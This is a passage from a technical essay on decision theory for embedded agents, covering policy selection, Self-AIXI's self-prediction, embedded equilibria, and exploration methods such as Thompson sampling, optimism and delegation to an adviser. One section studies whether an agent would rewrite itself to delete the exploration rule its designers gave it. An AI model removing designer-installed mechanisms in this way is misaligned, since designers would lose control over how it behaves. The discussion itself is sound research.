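For agents that act on proofs, the result depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases, using Peano arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. So if the agent reasons in ZFC and the predictor in Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right. It then proves that taking one box brings $1 million, and takes one box.

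If the agent and the predictor swap axioms, the agent can't prove that the predictor is reliable, but it can still prove what the predictor did. If the box is full, it proves that taking both brings $1,001,000, and if the box is empty, it proves that taking both brings $1,000. It takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this in advance, so it leaves the box empty. A comment under the post notes that the agent's choice is defensible, since the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are even consistent.

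Demski explains in a comment on *Predictable Exploration* why a shorter search for proofs can't serve the same purpose as the early market. An agent that always stopped very early would do well, because it could prove that if it took one box, the predictor would find a proof that it did. But the designer wants an agent that stops early here and thinks for longer where that helps. To decide whether to stop, the agent would need a moment early enough for the predictor to prove what it did next, but late enough for the agent to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. Without that check, it might still hope for the money from both boxes. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a moment exists. A logical inductor doesn't need the check, because it can learn to trust a stronger reasoner, within limits, without proving it sound. Demski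 therefore thinks a suitable moment probably exists for the market agent.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Another approach gets this problem right without any exploration steps. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent that has a finite list of models of its situation, called embedders. An embedder works like a game with an empty seat, in that one can put any agent in the seat and see how much it would earn. The agent chooses as follows:

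1. It puts itself in each model's seat and rejects any model whose expected payoff differs noticeably from what it really gets. This is the reality filter, and it becomes stricter over time.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates how much an agent that had learned the best strategy for that model would earn.
3. It picks the model with the highest estimate and acts as that agent would.

The table applies this to three models of the opaque box.

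| Model | Always take one | Always take both | Fits the results of taking both | Fits the results of taking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contents depend on the agent's policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | yes | yes |
| Always empty | $0 | $1,000 | yes | no |
| Always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | no | yes |

Suppose the agent has been taking both boxes and earning $1,000. The top two models pass the filter. The agent chooses the one that predicts the higher payoff, so it switches to taking one box. The "always full" model then also passes and predicts a payoff $1,000 higher, but if the agent reliably acts on it, the real payoff drops to $1,000 and the model fails.

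Optimism therefore partly replaces forced exploration, since it makes the agent test the most promising model it hasn't ruled out. With an infinite list of models, the agent could keep testing forever. For example, if pressing a button gives an electric shock, some model will always predict that the next press brings a reward, so the agent will keep pressing.

The agent can also fail if a predictor targets its decision theory. Suppose the predictor works out which of two boxes that theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also pretty enough to be worth $10. The agent knows what each box would have earned on past rounds, so the one it didn't take always looks better, and it ends up taking each about half the time. It earns about $5 a round on average, while always taking the same box would have earned about $500.

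The 2018 write-up leaves open whether the agent eventually does as well as the best strategy for every reasonable model that keeps passing the filter, and its author suspected that it doesn't. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, proves that it does under a stricter filter and some extra conditions. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, asymptotic decision theory required an assumption that rules out Newcomb-like problems. This is a serious limit because those problems were the main reason to want the theory.

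Demski sees policy selection as a better way to get what this theory promised. The early market takes over the embedder's role. Its prices don't yet reflect what the predictor did, so under those prices the prediction can still depend on which policy is chosen.

### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because success depends on choosing f well and he has no principle for choosing it. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a stranger looks up a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, he asks the agent for $100. If it is even, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Before the agent knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the agent has worked out that the digit is odd, paying only loses it $100. The agent will pay only if the early market couldn't calculate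 the digit.

A slower-growing f protects against easier calculations, but it also means the agent chooses using a less informed market. If f(n) is log₂ n and the market's beliefs become sensible at stage 100, the agent won't choose sensible policies until step 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early prices, so nobody can say in advance at which stage the beliefs will become sensible.

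Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto answered that extra layers give more protection against learning too much but also leave the decision to a less sensible market, so the same trade-off remains. He argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that agents that decide without regard to later information probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because a bad starting belief can trap them.

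The early market also can't evaluate every way of using later prices. Demski expects that policies based on a few key beliefs would achieve a lot, as NicerBot's single estimate does, but he doesn't know how to pick those beliefs. He is also fairly sure that the method fails on Troll Bridge, because as long as f keeps growing, the early market eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad.

### When both players want to decide first

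By 2019 Demski had deeper doubts. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats policy selection as a compromise version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it learned anything. Such an agent has an advantage over opponents who react to it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly commits to going straight makes a reactive opponent swerve, but if both commit before looking at each other, they crash.

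Demski describes two such agents as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to settle its policy before the other does, so each has less time to think, even though choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action. Ignoring what they know also makes it harder for them to agree. People's expectations of one another match partly because they have long dealt with the same world, but two agents that ignore their experience have no reason to start from the same beliefs.

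He concluded that agents need to learn which equilibrium they are in, usually by playing repeatedly or imagining that they do. This doesn't guarantee a good result either, because repeated games have many equilibria and some are very bad for everyone. Demski still thought that an agent should choose its policy without regard to its ordinary observations, but no longer thought it should also disregard the results of its own calculations. He was uncomfortable treating the two differently. He suggested that an agent might learn from experience when to ignore what it knows, but he wasn't sure this would help two agents coordinate.

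## Can an agent that predicts its own actions learn to trust itself?

In policy selection, an early stage of an agent decides what a later stage will do, whereas an agent that chooses one action at a time can only predict its later choices. If it wrongly predicts that it won't follow through on a good plan, it may reject the plan and never learn that it would have followed through.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

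AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, avoids this problem by planning all its actions. It takes the action with the highest expected return, averaged over its weighted list of computable environments, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. This requires searching through all possible futures, which no computer could do. AIXI doesn't need a self-model, because it plans its later actions and assumes it will perform them. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, remarks that for AIXI "deliberation crowds out prediction", which is what Levi claimed about people.

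In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of the planning with a learned self-model. Besides its weights for environments, it keeps weights for the policies it might be following. Whenever it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely. If h is everything that has happened so far, the value of an action a is

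Q(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π|h) Σ_ν w(ν|h) · q_π,ν(h, a).

Here ω(π|h) is the weight of policy π, w(ν|h) is the weight of environment ν, and q_π,ν(h, a) is the expected return from taking a in ν and following π afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q, so it optimises only its present action and predicts its later ones. Expected Sarsa also values actions by the agent's own future behaviour, but its designer supplies the action probabilities, whereas Self-AIXI has to learn them.

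One step of optimisation may seem too little, but the steps can build on one another. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always makes a one-step improvement, it predicts later actions that include such improvements, so the next improvement starts from a better forecast. Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's in this way. More exactly, the expected difference between the two goes to zero in every environment the agent considers, if we judge both values by the agent's own weights. The proof has three steps:

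1. The agent's real policy is among those it considers, so its predictions of its own actions become accurate.
2. The best single action is then hardly better than what the self-model already expected. Call the average improvement still available β.
3. If no single change of action would help much, the whole policy is close to optimal.

The last step isn't true in general, as an agent may need to change two actions together. Catt and colleagues therefore add an assumption. Let the shortfall be the difference between the best achievable value and the value the agent expects from its own behaviour. On average, the shortfall after the worst action it could take must be at most (1+α) times the shortfall after the action it does take, where 1+α is less than 1/γ. The agent's own shortfall is then less than

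β / (1 − γ(1+α)).

With γ = 0.9, α must be below about 0.11. The bound is 10β if α is 0, about 18β if α is 0.05, and 100β if α is 0.1.

Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". They conjecture, without proof, that Self-AIXI meets it except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which weight all programs by simplicity. If so, the conjecture fails for the kind of prior that makes AIXI universal.

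Catt and colleagues need another assumption about untried actions to show that Self-AIXI also does as well as AIXI in the real environment. They assume that the agent's predictions become accurate for the course of action AIXI would have taken, even if Self-AIXI takes a different one.

Their experiments don't settle the question, because the agents explore. The team compared approximations of the two agents on five small problems, with one run of 10,000 steps on each. The self-predicting version did better on three, including a maze where it finished with an average reward of 1.08 per step, compared with −1.0 for the other version. The two did about equally well on the remaining problems. Both versions acted at random with probability 0.2 × 0.999ᵗ at step t, or about 200 times per run, mostly in the first half. Both also simulated 500 possible futures before each choice, so neither relied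 only on one-step planning.

### Sink or swim

Wyeth reports an example from Diffractor in which the assumption fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. It would much rather stay where it is than drown.

Suppose the agent knows that staying on the shore is worth 0.5, swimming across 1 and drowning 0. If it were in the water, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim. But on the shore it chooses only whether to jump, and it relies on its self-model to predict whether it would then swim. If it predicts less than an even chance of swimming, it stays.

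A simple way for the agent to model itself is with a Beta distribution, which works like a record of past results. Beta(1, 2) counts as one swim and two drownings, so it gives a 1/3 chance of swimming, and each real swim adds one to the first number. Jumping then looks worth 1/3, less than the 0.5 the agent expects from staying, so it stays. It correctly predicts that it will stay and gets the 0.5 it expected, so nothing corrects its opinion of what it would do in the water. The agent is wrong about itself in the same way that the first player in the dropping-out game was wrong about his opponent.

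In a single round, this agent's shortfall is 0 after staying, because the agent has no choices left. After jumping, the shortfall is 2/3, because the agent could get 1 but expects only 1/3. No multiple of 0 is as large as 2/3, so the policy isn't sensible off-policy.

Now suppose the agent faces the same choice every day, and an exploration rule sometimes makes it jump.

| Forced jumps, each followed by swimming | Self-model | Predicted chance of swimming | Better choice |
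|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 | stay |
| 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 | equally good |
| 2 | Beta(3, 2) | 3/5 | jump |

Two forced jumps are enough. With ε = 0.1, the rule makes the agent jump on one day in twenty, so this takes about 40 days on average. Each forced jump also increases the agent's reward, since it earns 1 instead of 0.5. A more distrustful agent that starts from Beta(1, 99) needs 99 swims, or about 1,980 days.

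### Noise in the water

So far the exploration rule has applied only on the shore. If it also applies in the water, where the agent again has two actions, it makes the agent sink 5 per cent of the time. Each of the two forced jumps then ends well with probability 0.95, and both do with probability 0.9025. If drowning is permanent, about one agent in ten dies before learning to trust itself.

If the agent loses only that day's reward when it drowns, it can keep collecting data, but its predicted chance of swimming settles at 0.95. This prediction is correct as long as the agent explores. If staying is worth 0.97, the agent should therefore stay, whereas an agent that never slipped should jump. If the designers later switch exploration off, jumping becomes worth 1. The agent will still stay, because its self-model still predicts a 0.95 chance of swimming and it no longer jumps to find out that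 this has changed.

Longer swims make the limit tighter. If crossing takes 14 strokes and the agent could sink on any of them, it does better by staying, for the same reason that a Sarsa agent avoids the 14-step ledge. Forced exploration corrects an agent's unfounded distrust of itself, but also gives it a real reason for some distrust.

A designer who knows where mistakes are fatal can force the agent to jump into the water, then stop forcing its actions once it is in. The agent then learns what it deliberately does there, and its trust in itself rises towards 1. But this works only if the agent already knows that sinking is bad, because it has no safe way to learn this.

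Another remedy is to plan further ahead. An agent that chooses its next two actions together sees that it can jump and then swim, so it jumps without any practice. But if the good outcome depends on ten later choices, the agent has to plan that much further. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents don't need the assumption about untried actions if they keep planning further ahead over time and the errors in their calculations shrink to zero. Planning further ahead brings back much of the search that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

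### When an agent should distrust itself

Wyeth illustrates a drawback of planning ahead with a case suggested by Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms radiation can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

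Suppose finishing the work in the room is worth 1, misbehaving there 0 and staying out 0.5. If the radiation disrupts four visits in five, going in is worth 0.2 on average. A robot that plans all its actions values going in at 1 and enters, but a robot that has learned to predict itself values it at 0.2 and stays out. Relying on self-prediction keeps this robot out of danger, but it also kept the swimmer on the shore. Wyeth concludes that this trade-off seems to be inherent.

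He therefore studies an agent that plans only one step ahead, which he calls self-reflective AIXI. It doesn't keep separate weights for policies and environments. It has a single distribution, ξ, over whole histories, in which its own actions appear alongside its observations and rewards. Its rule is to take the action a that maximises

E_ξ[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h, a],

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ_t is its discount. This is conditional expected utility, so the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world.

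An agent that predicts its own actions needs hypotheses that can describe its own behaviour. AIXI's ordinary hypotheses can't do this, because no program can compute what AIXI does. Wyeth uses a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult it. The resulting distribution gives every finite history a probability above zero, so the agent never divides by zero. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of some action very close to zero.

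Wyeth represents the radiation as a rule that may replace the agent's chosen action with another. If the rule always gives every action a fixed minimum probability above zero, the agent's estimate for each action converges to that action's true value, which takes later disruptions into account. The agent then comes to choose nearly optimally whenever the rule doesn't replace its choice. The radiation thus serves as forced exploration, and Wyeth admits in a footnote that he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate". Without a minimum probability, the agent's predictions could become accurate overall and still be badly wrong about an action it hardly ever takes.

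The agent also can't compensate for a disruption, even when it understands it. If the radiation always swaps two actions, the agent learns which action leads to the better result when actually carried out, chooses that one, and so ends up taking the other. Wyeth considers this reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to take if it has control. A different variant of AIXI, which works out afterwards which actions it really took, can deal with the swap.

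### The self-trust theorem

If nothing disrupts an agent's actions, it gains nothing from being cautious about itself, and ideally it would end up behaving as well as AIXI. Wyeth tried to prove that it does if it trusts itself enough. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment and the hypothesis "I am in this environment, and I choose by my actual rule". It states that for any margin, however small, there is a level of confidence in this hypothesis, short of certainty, that keeps the agent's value within that margin of the best possible.

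The theorem would have been useful because the agent would only have to believe that it will keep choosing by the same one-step rule, without assuming that it will act well. For the result to hold at all later times, Wyeth also assumed a single best action at every step. When actions tie, the agent picks at random, and an unlucky series of picks could look like evidence that it follows some other rule.

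Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is broken, which was still on the post in May 2026. The fault is in the first lemma, which was supposed to show that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its actions by much. The proof repeatedly replaces the value of the agent's future behaviour with the value of the best next action. That isn't valid for actions the agent doesn't take, because its estimates for them can be too low. Wyeth thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle may make it possible to repair the theorem, but he doesn't think it is true as stated.

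A single round of sink or swim shows how such an underestimate can persist despite strong self-trust. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent to the hypothesis that it follows its actual rule and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that it is faulty and will jump in and drown, and that its rule in fact makes it stay. The first hypothesis then gives jumping a probability of zero, so the agent concludes that if it jumps, it must be faulty and will drown. It therefore stays, and would do the same if its self-trust were 99.99 per cent.

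If the agent's rule makes it jump, the same beliefs lead to the opposite conclusion. The trusted hypothesis then predicts a jump, so jumping is worth 0.99 and the agent jumps. Both outcomes are consistent, as in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge. A cooperative oracle might help by selecting the better one.

Forced exploration can remove the bad outcome here. If the agent knows that its exploration rule makes it jump 5 per cent of the time, a jump no longer proves that it is faulty. The probability that it is following its actual rule, given a jump, is

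(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

Jumping is then worth 0.83, or 0.79 if the agent also explores in the water, and staying is no longer consistent. This requires the rule to force a jump slightly more than 1 per cent of the time. The more weight the agent gives to the possibility that it is faulty, the more it has to explore.

### Agents that model one another

Self-AIXI can learn to predict itself only if its own policy is among those it considers. In game theory, the corresponding condition for predicting other players is known as a grain of truth. Suppose ρ is an agent's distribution over histories and υ is the true one. The agent has a grain of truth if, for some constant C greater than zero,

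ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h) for every finite history h.

For example, an agent that gives the truth a prior weight of 0.001 meets the condition with C = 0.001. Its predictions then almost surely converge to the true probabilities along the history that occurs, even if the world keeps changing. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this condition in 1993 to show that Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and see one another's actions.

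A rich set of hypotheses that meets the condition is hard to find. Suppose each of two players believes that the other picks actions with fixed probabilities. Both are wrong, because both are learning and their probabilities change. If we add learners of the other's present type to each player's hypotheses, both players start to behave differently, and their new behaviour may again be missing from the hypotheses. AIXI has the same difficulty, because it considers only worlds that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate a world that contains another AIXI.

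Reflective oracles break this circle. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used them in 2016 to build a set of possible worlds, some of which contain other agents that reason about the same set. The three also showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, though there may be no way to tell how close it is.

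The 2016 result was about agents that plan like AIXI. Catt and colleagues left open which interesting sets of policies contain Self-AIXI. In 2025, Wyeth and others showed that reflective oracles provide such a set. Meulemans and colleagues, who reached a similar result independently, also propose a second kind of oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of one universal mixture. This oracle is closer to ordinary learned predictors, but all the agents that use it must share a prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

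These results meet just one of the two conditions that Self-AIXI needs, because a grain of truth makes predictions accurate only for what actually happens. The agent that stays on its island can have a grain of truth, predict each day perfectly, and still be wrong about what it would do in the water.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues study multi-agent settings in which each agent uses a single distribution to predict its own actions and everything else. They call these agents embedded because each treats itself as part of the world it predicts. If two agents have similar programs, each can take its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

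They describe the result of such reasoning as a subjective embedded equilibrium. It consists of a policy and a distribution for each agent, and it has two requirements:

1. Each agent's policy is a best response to its own distribution, where it values actions by conditional expected utility.
2. Each agent's distribution gives the true probabilities of everything that it does and observes.

The first requirement can be met only if every action has a value, including actions with probability zero. While agents are still learning, Meulemans and colleagues avoid zero probabilities by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", which means that an agent's distribution gives every finite history and every next action a positive probability. An agent meets this condition if it gives some weight to a world in which everything happens at random.

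This condition constrains the agent's beliefs but doesn't make it try anything. It can also make the agent's estimate of an action's value arbitrary. If the agent's other remaining hypotheses all rule out some action, conditioning on that action gives the random world all the weight, however little it had before. If rewards in that world are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent values the action at 0.5. It will never take the action if its present policy is worth 0.6, even if the action would bring a reward of 1 every time.

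In the limit, an agent may become certain of its policy and give some actions zero probability, which leaves probabilities conditional on those actions undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them using a conditional completion. They take a sequence of distributions that give everything a positive probability and approach the agent's own, and use the limits of the conditional probabilities along that sequence. The idea comes from Spohn's dependency equilibria, and it has the same weakness, which is that the result depends on the sequence chosen. Joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium if the sequence links the two agents' rare defections, but not if it makes them independent. Agents who never defect can't find out which is right.

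Meulemans and colleagues also define an objective version, the embedded equilibrium, in which something outside the agents fixes the completion. For example, a researcher might run every agent from the same parameters, so that no agent can change its policy without changing the others' too. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but not vice versa. A Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium in which one agent changing its policy leaves the others' policies unchanged.

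If agents also have to learn what their rewards are, the concept of subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that every departure from its policy would be disastrous, which is possible even if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of belief to trap AIXI.

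Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents need robust exploration to test such beliefs. They note that the value of information alone is often not enough to make an agent try an action that it expects to end in disaster. They don't force their own agents to explore, but they mention more active methods, such as Thompson sampling, and leave adapting these to embedded agents for later research.

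Adding forced exploration could undo the hoped-for cooperation. In one example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from a list of deterministic policies. Cooperating is better than defecting by 1 if the other is a copy, because the copy will cooperate too, and worse by 1 if it isn't. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

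Suppose the initial probability of a copy is 0.3. Suppose also that, against an opponent who defects, 50 per cent of the policies on the list (by weight) defect in the first round, 35 per cent defect in the first two rounds and 20 per cent always defect.

| Rounds of joint defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | defect |
| 1 | 0.46 | defect |
| 2 | 0.55 | cooperate |

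The agents defect twice and then cooperate forever, because each matching move is further evidence that they are copies. If they initially gave this a probability of 0.1, the probability would never rise above one half, and they would always defect.

If each agent explores separately with ε = 0.1, there is a 9.5 per cent chance in any round that exactly one of them departs from what both intended, so their moves will probably differ within about ten rounds. Exact copies with deterministic policies can't make different moves after the same history. After the first mismatch, each agent therefore assigns zero probability to the other being a copy, and both intend to defect from then on. A wider prior could allow for copies that make separate random draws, but a defection would then be weaker evidence of what the other agent is about to do, because it might be only a random draw.

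## What could replace forced exploration, and would an agent keep it?

The agents discussed so far keep whatever exploration rule their designers give them. An agent that could rewrite its own program might remove the rule, in which case its designers would need another way to get it to try untested actions.

### Would an agent delete its exploration rule?

In *Musings on Exploration*, Diffractor predicts that an agent with an exploration step would "self-modify it away as it grew up". A rule that sometimes overrides the policy the agent believes is best can only lower its expected utility, as judged by its own beliefs. AIXI, for example, expects more utility from its own policy than from that policy with random steps added.

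Suppose the market agent in the five-and-ten problem values the five at 0.5 and the ten at 0.01, when the ten is really worth 1. If its exploration rule makes it take the ten on 1 per cent of rounds, it expects to lose 0.0049 a round by following the rule. It would therefore delete the rule and take the five forever.

A commenter on the post replies that an agent would keep its exploration steps if they were useful and it could recognise this. Suppose the agent knows that, without the rule, its market has a probability c of settling on the worse action. In the long run, deleting the rule yields an average of 1 − 0.5c a round and keeping it yields 0.995, because an agent that keeps the rule learns which action is better and takes the worse one only 1 per cent of the time. So the agent should keep the rule if c is above 1 per cent.

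Diffractor's argument assumes that the agent trusts its present estimates and uses them to judge the rule. The commenter's argument also assumes that the agent understands how it forms its estimates and can forecast how they would go wrong without the rule. An ideal Bayesian has no such extra knowledge, because its probabilities already include its doubts. If it suspected that it undervalued the ten, it would raise its estimate. The commenter's argument therefore seems better suited to agents with limited computing power, whose estimates may not reflect everything they know about themselves.

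Diffractor admits that exploration steps would help an AIXI whose prior makes it expect hell if it ever departs from its policy. But this agent would also have the strongest incentive to delete them. An agent that learns only from experience has never tried deleting the exploration rule, so its estimate of what would follow may be as poor as its estimate of taking the ten.

The commenter thinks the chicken rule is easier to defend than random exploration, because the agent could see that it would lose its ability to reason about alternatives without the rule, and because the rule may never have to be triggered. The commenter compares the decision to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which what you would do on seeing a full box affects whether you see one. Similarly, what the agent would do if it found a proof about its own action affects how well it can reason when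 it finds none. The commenter thinks an agent might even rely on the rule in general but decide not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge.

### Paying for information

Diffractor would prefer an agent that explores only when it expects no irreversible harm and expects the information to be worth what it gives up to get it. Bayes-optimal agents, which plan ahead using their beliefs and account for what they will learn, explore this way.

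Suppose arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B pays the same amount every time, which is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. A single pull of B settles which it is. With n rounds left, an agent that tries B once and then keeps to the better arm expects

0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4.

| Rounds left | Never try B | Try B once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 59.6 |

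The test is worthwhile if more than four rounds remain. Suppose B also has a 0.2 probability of destroying the agent, leaving a 0.6 probability that it yields 0 and does no harm. With n rounds remaining, trying B has an expected value of 0.5n − 0.3. This is always less than the 0.5n the agent expects without trying B, so it never tries it.

This agent explores as part of choosing the best action. It pulls B because B is best by its estimates, so a predictor who knows those estimates can foresee the pull. But the agent leaves an action untested if it expects the test to lose too much reward, and it may be wrong about that. Leike cites proofs by Laurent Orseau that in some computable worlds, the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't learn to act optimally.

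The agent also has to value information by how much it helps earn reward. Leike gives the example of three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. An agent that wants reward should concentrate on finding out which of the first two is better. A purely curious agent would keep pulling the third arm long after it was clear that the arm was bad, because each pull is equally informative about the arm it tests.

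The value of information can also depend on whether the agent predicts that it will act on what it learns. Suppose ten rounds are left, there is no danger of destruction, and the agent predicts that it will switch to B with probability r if B turns out to pay 1. Trying B is then worth 4.7 + 0.9r, and never trying it is worth 5. The agent therefore tries B only if r is above one third, and won't try it if it expects to ignore the result. Leike met a similar problem when he considered defining exploration potential in terms of the agent's own future policy. He noted that if the agent used this quantity to choose its actions, the definition would become a self-referential equation that might be very hard to solve.

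Garrabrant's market agent can't reason about the value of information, because it scores each round separately and gives an action no credit for improving later rounds.

### Thompson sampling

Planning for every possible discovery takes an enormous amount of computation. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts for a while on one hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, takes much less, and another commenter on Diffractor's post gives this as the reason for using it. For a finite list of finite worlds, a program can do the sampling in polynomial time. The commenter believes, but is not certain, that no program can find the Bayes-optimal policy that quickly.

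In the example with two arms, the agent has a 0.2 probability of drawing the hypothesis that B yields 1, and it tries B whenever it draws that hypothesis. It does this even in the last round, when it can no longer use the result. It also does this when B might be deadly, because it treats a hypothesis in which B destroys the agent as just another one in which A is better. If B is deadly with probability 0.2, the agent's chance of destroying itself in the first round is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

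Ignoring how bad an action might be also protects the agent from some mistaken fears. An agent that assigns 99 per cent probability to a world where departing from its policy leads to hell, and the rest to a harmless world, will still draw the harmless one about once in a hundred draws and test it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in any world on a countable list, even if the worlds are random and only partly observable.

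Acting on one hypothesis for several steps also makes Thompson sampling better than epsilon-greedy exploration at finding rewards that require a long sequence of actions. If a Thompson sampler assigns 1 per cent probability to the hypothesis that ten unusual actions in a row lead to a reward, it carries out all ten on about one draw in a hundred.

Thompson sampling has no separate exploration step, but it still depends on a random draw. A predictor who can't see the draw can't respond to it, so the agent may learn only what an action earns when nobody expected it, as Garrabrant's agent did. An agent with unlimited computing power would also have a reason to delete Thompson sampling, since it would expect the Bayes-optimal policy to do at least as well.

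### Optimism

An optimistic agent gives each action a score at the high end of what its evidence allows, and takes the action with the highest score. UCB1, a standard rule for bandits, tries each arm once and then uses the score

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. Suppose that after 100 rounds arm A has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls and arm B 0.3 over 10. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.26, so the agent pulls B. If B still averages 0.3 after 20 more pulls, its score falls to about 0.86 and A's is about 0.93, so the agent returns to A. The logarithm keeps growing, so B's score slowly rises while the agent neglects it, and the agent eventually tries it again.

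How long an optimistic agent keeps exploring depends on the version of the rule. Leike ran several bandit methods on arms that paid out with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. An optimistic version given the number of rounds in advance stopped exploring at about step 700. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy both explored throughout, but epsilon-greedy was less effective.

The scores are calculated without randomness, so a predictor who can repeat the calculation foresees every trial. An optimist that keeps an average for each action therefore learns to take the 5 in the 5-or-10 problem if it faces such a predictor.

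Traps are a more serious problem, because a high score for an unfamiliar action reflects only how good it might be. An optimistic agent tries arm B because it might give a reward of 1, even in the version where B is deadly. If the agent could rewrite itself, whether it kept its optimism would depend on how it judged the change. Optimism would look right if the agent used its inflated scores, but would look like a waste of reward if it used its averages.

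### Delegation to an adviser

If nobody can test a dangerous action safely, an agent may have to learn about it from someone who already knows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent an extra action that lets an adviser choose for it. The adviser's choice affects the world as the agent's own would, and the agent sees what the adviser did and what followed.

Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small fixed probability in every situation. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the adviser. It proceeds as follows:

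1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and finds the best action under that hypothesis.
2. It checks whether every hypothesis it still considers says that the adviser might take this action.
3. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has become too small.

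In the Heaven or Hell problem, where one of two actions is a trap, the agent delegates once and sees the adviser take the left-hand action. A safe adviser would never do this if that action were the trap, so the agent rules out that possibility and takes the left-hand action itself from then on.

Kosoy proves bounds on both the agent's loss and its use of the adviser. If the agent's effective planning horizon grows 10,000-fold, say from 10⁴ steps to 10⁸, the bound on its average loss per step falls by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The agent can also eventually do much better than the adviser. In a bandit problem without traps, for example, an adviser who picks arms at random is acceptable.

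The method requires finite lists of situations, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to set its parameters in advance for a particular discount factor. The bounds also get worse as the list of hypotheses grows.

Diffractor recommends delegation early in an agent's life. The commenter who warned of hypotheses that mislead the agent at a critical moment thinks the agent may need help later too. The commenter points out that a delegating agent can ask the adviser for help at that moment.

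Under delegation, a human adviser tests untried actions by deliberately choosing them, so the agent doesn't need noise to test them. But Kosoy's worlds respond only to actions. In a world where a predictor treats the agent differently from the adviser, the adviser's results may not show what the agent would get.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe an agent that tests untried actions without a noise term and without an adviser. It faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and chooses both an action and an estimate of what it will earn. The agent considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an action and promise a reward for it. It is boundedly rational in the theory's sense if it meets two conditions:

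1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its actual rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests that hypothesis infinitely often. In the tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

So the agent may reject a generous promise only if it keeps checking such promises and they keep failing.

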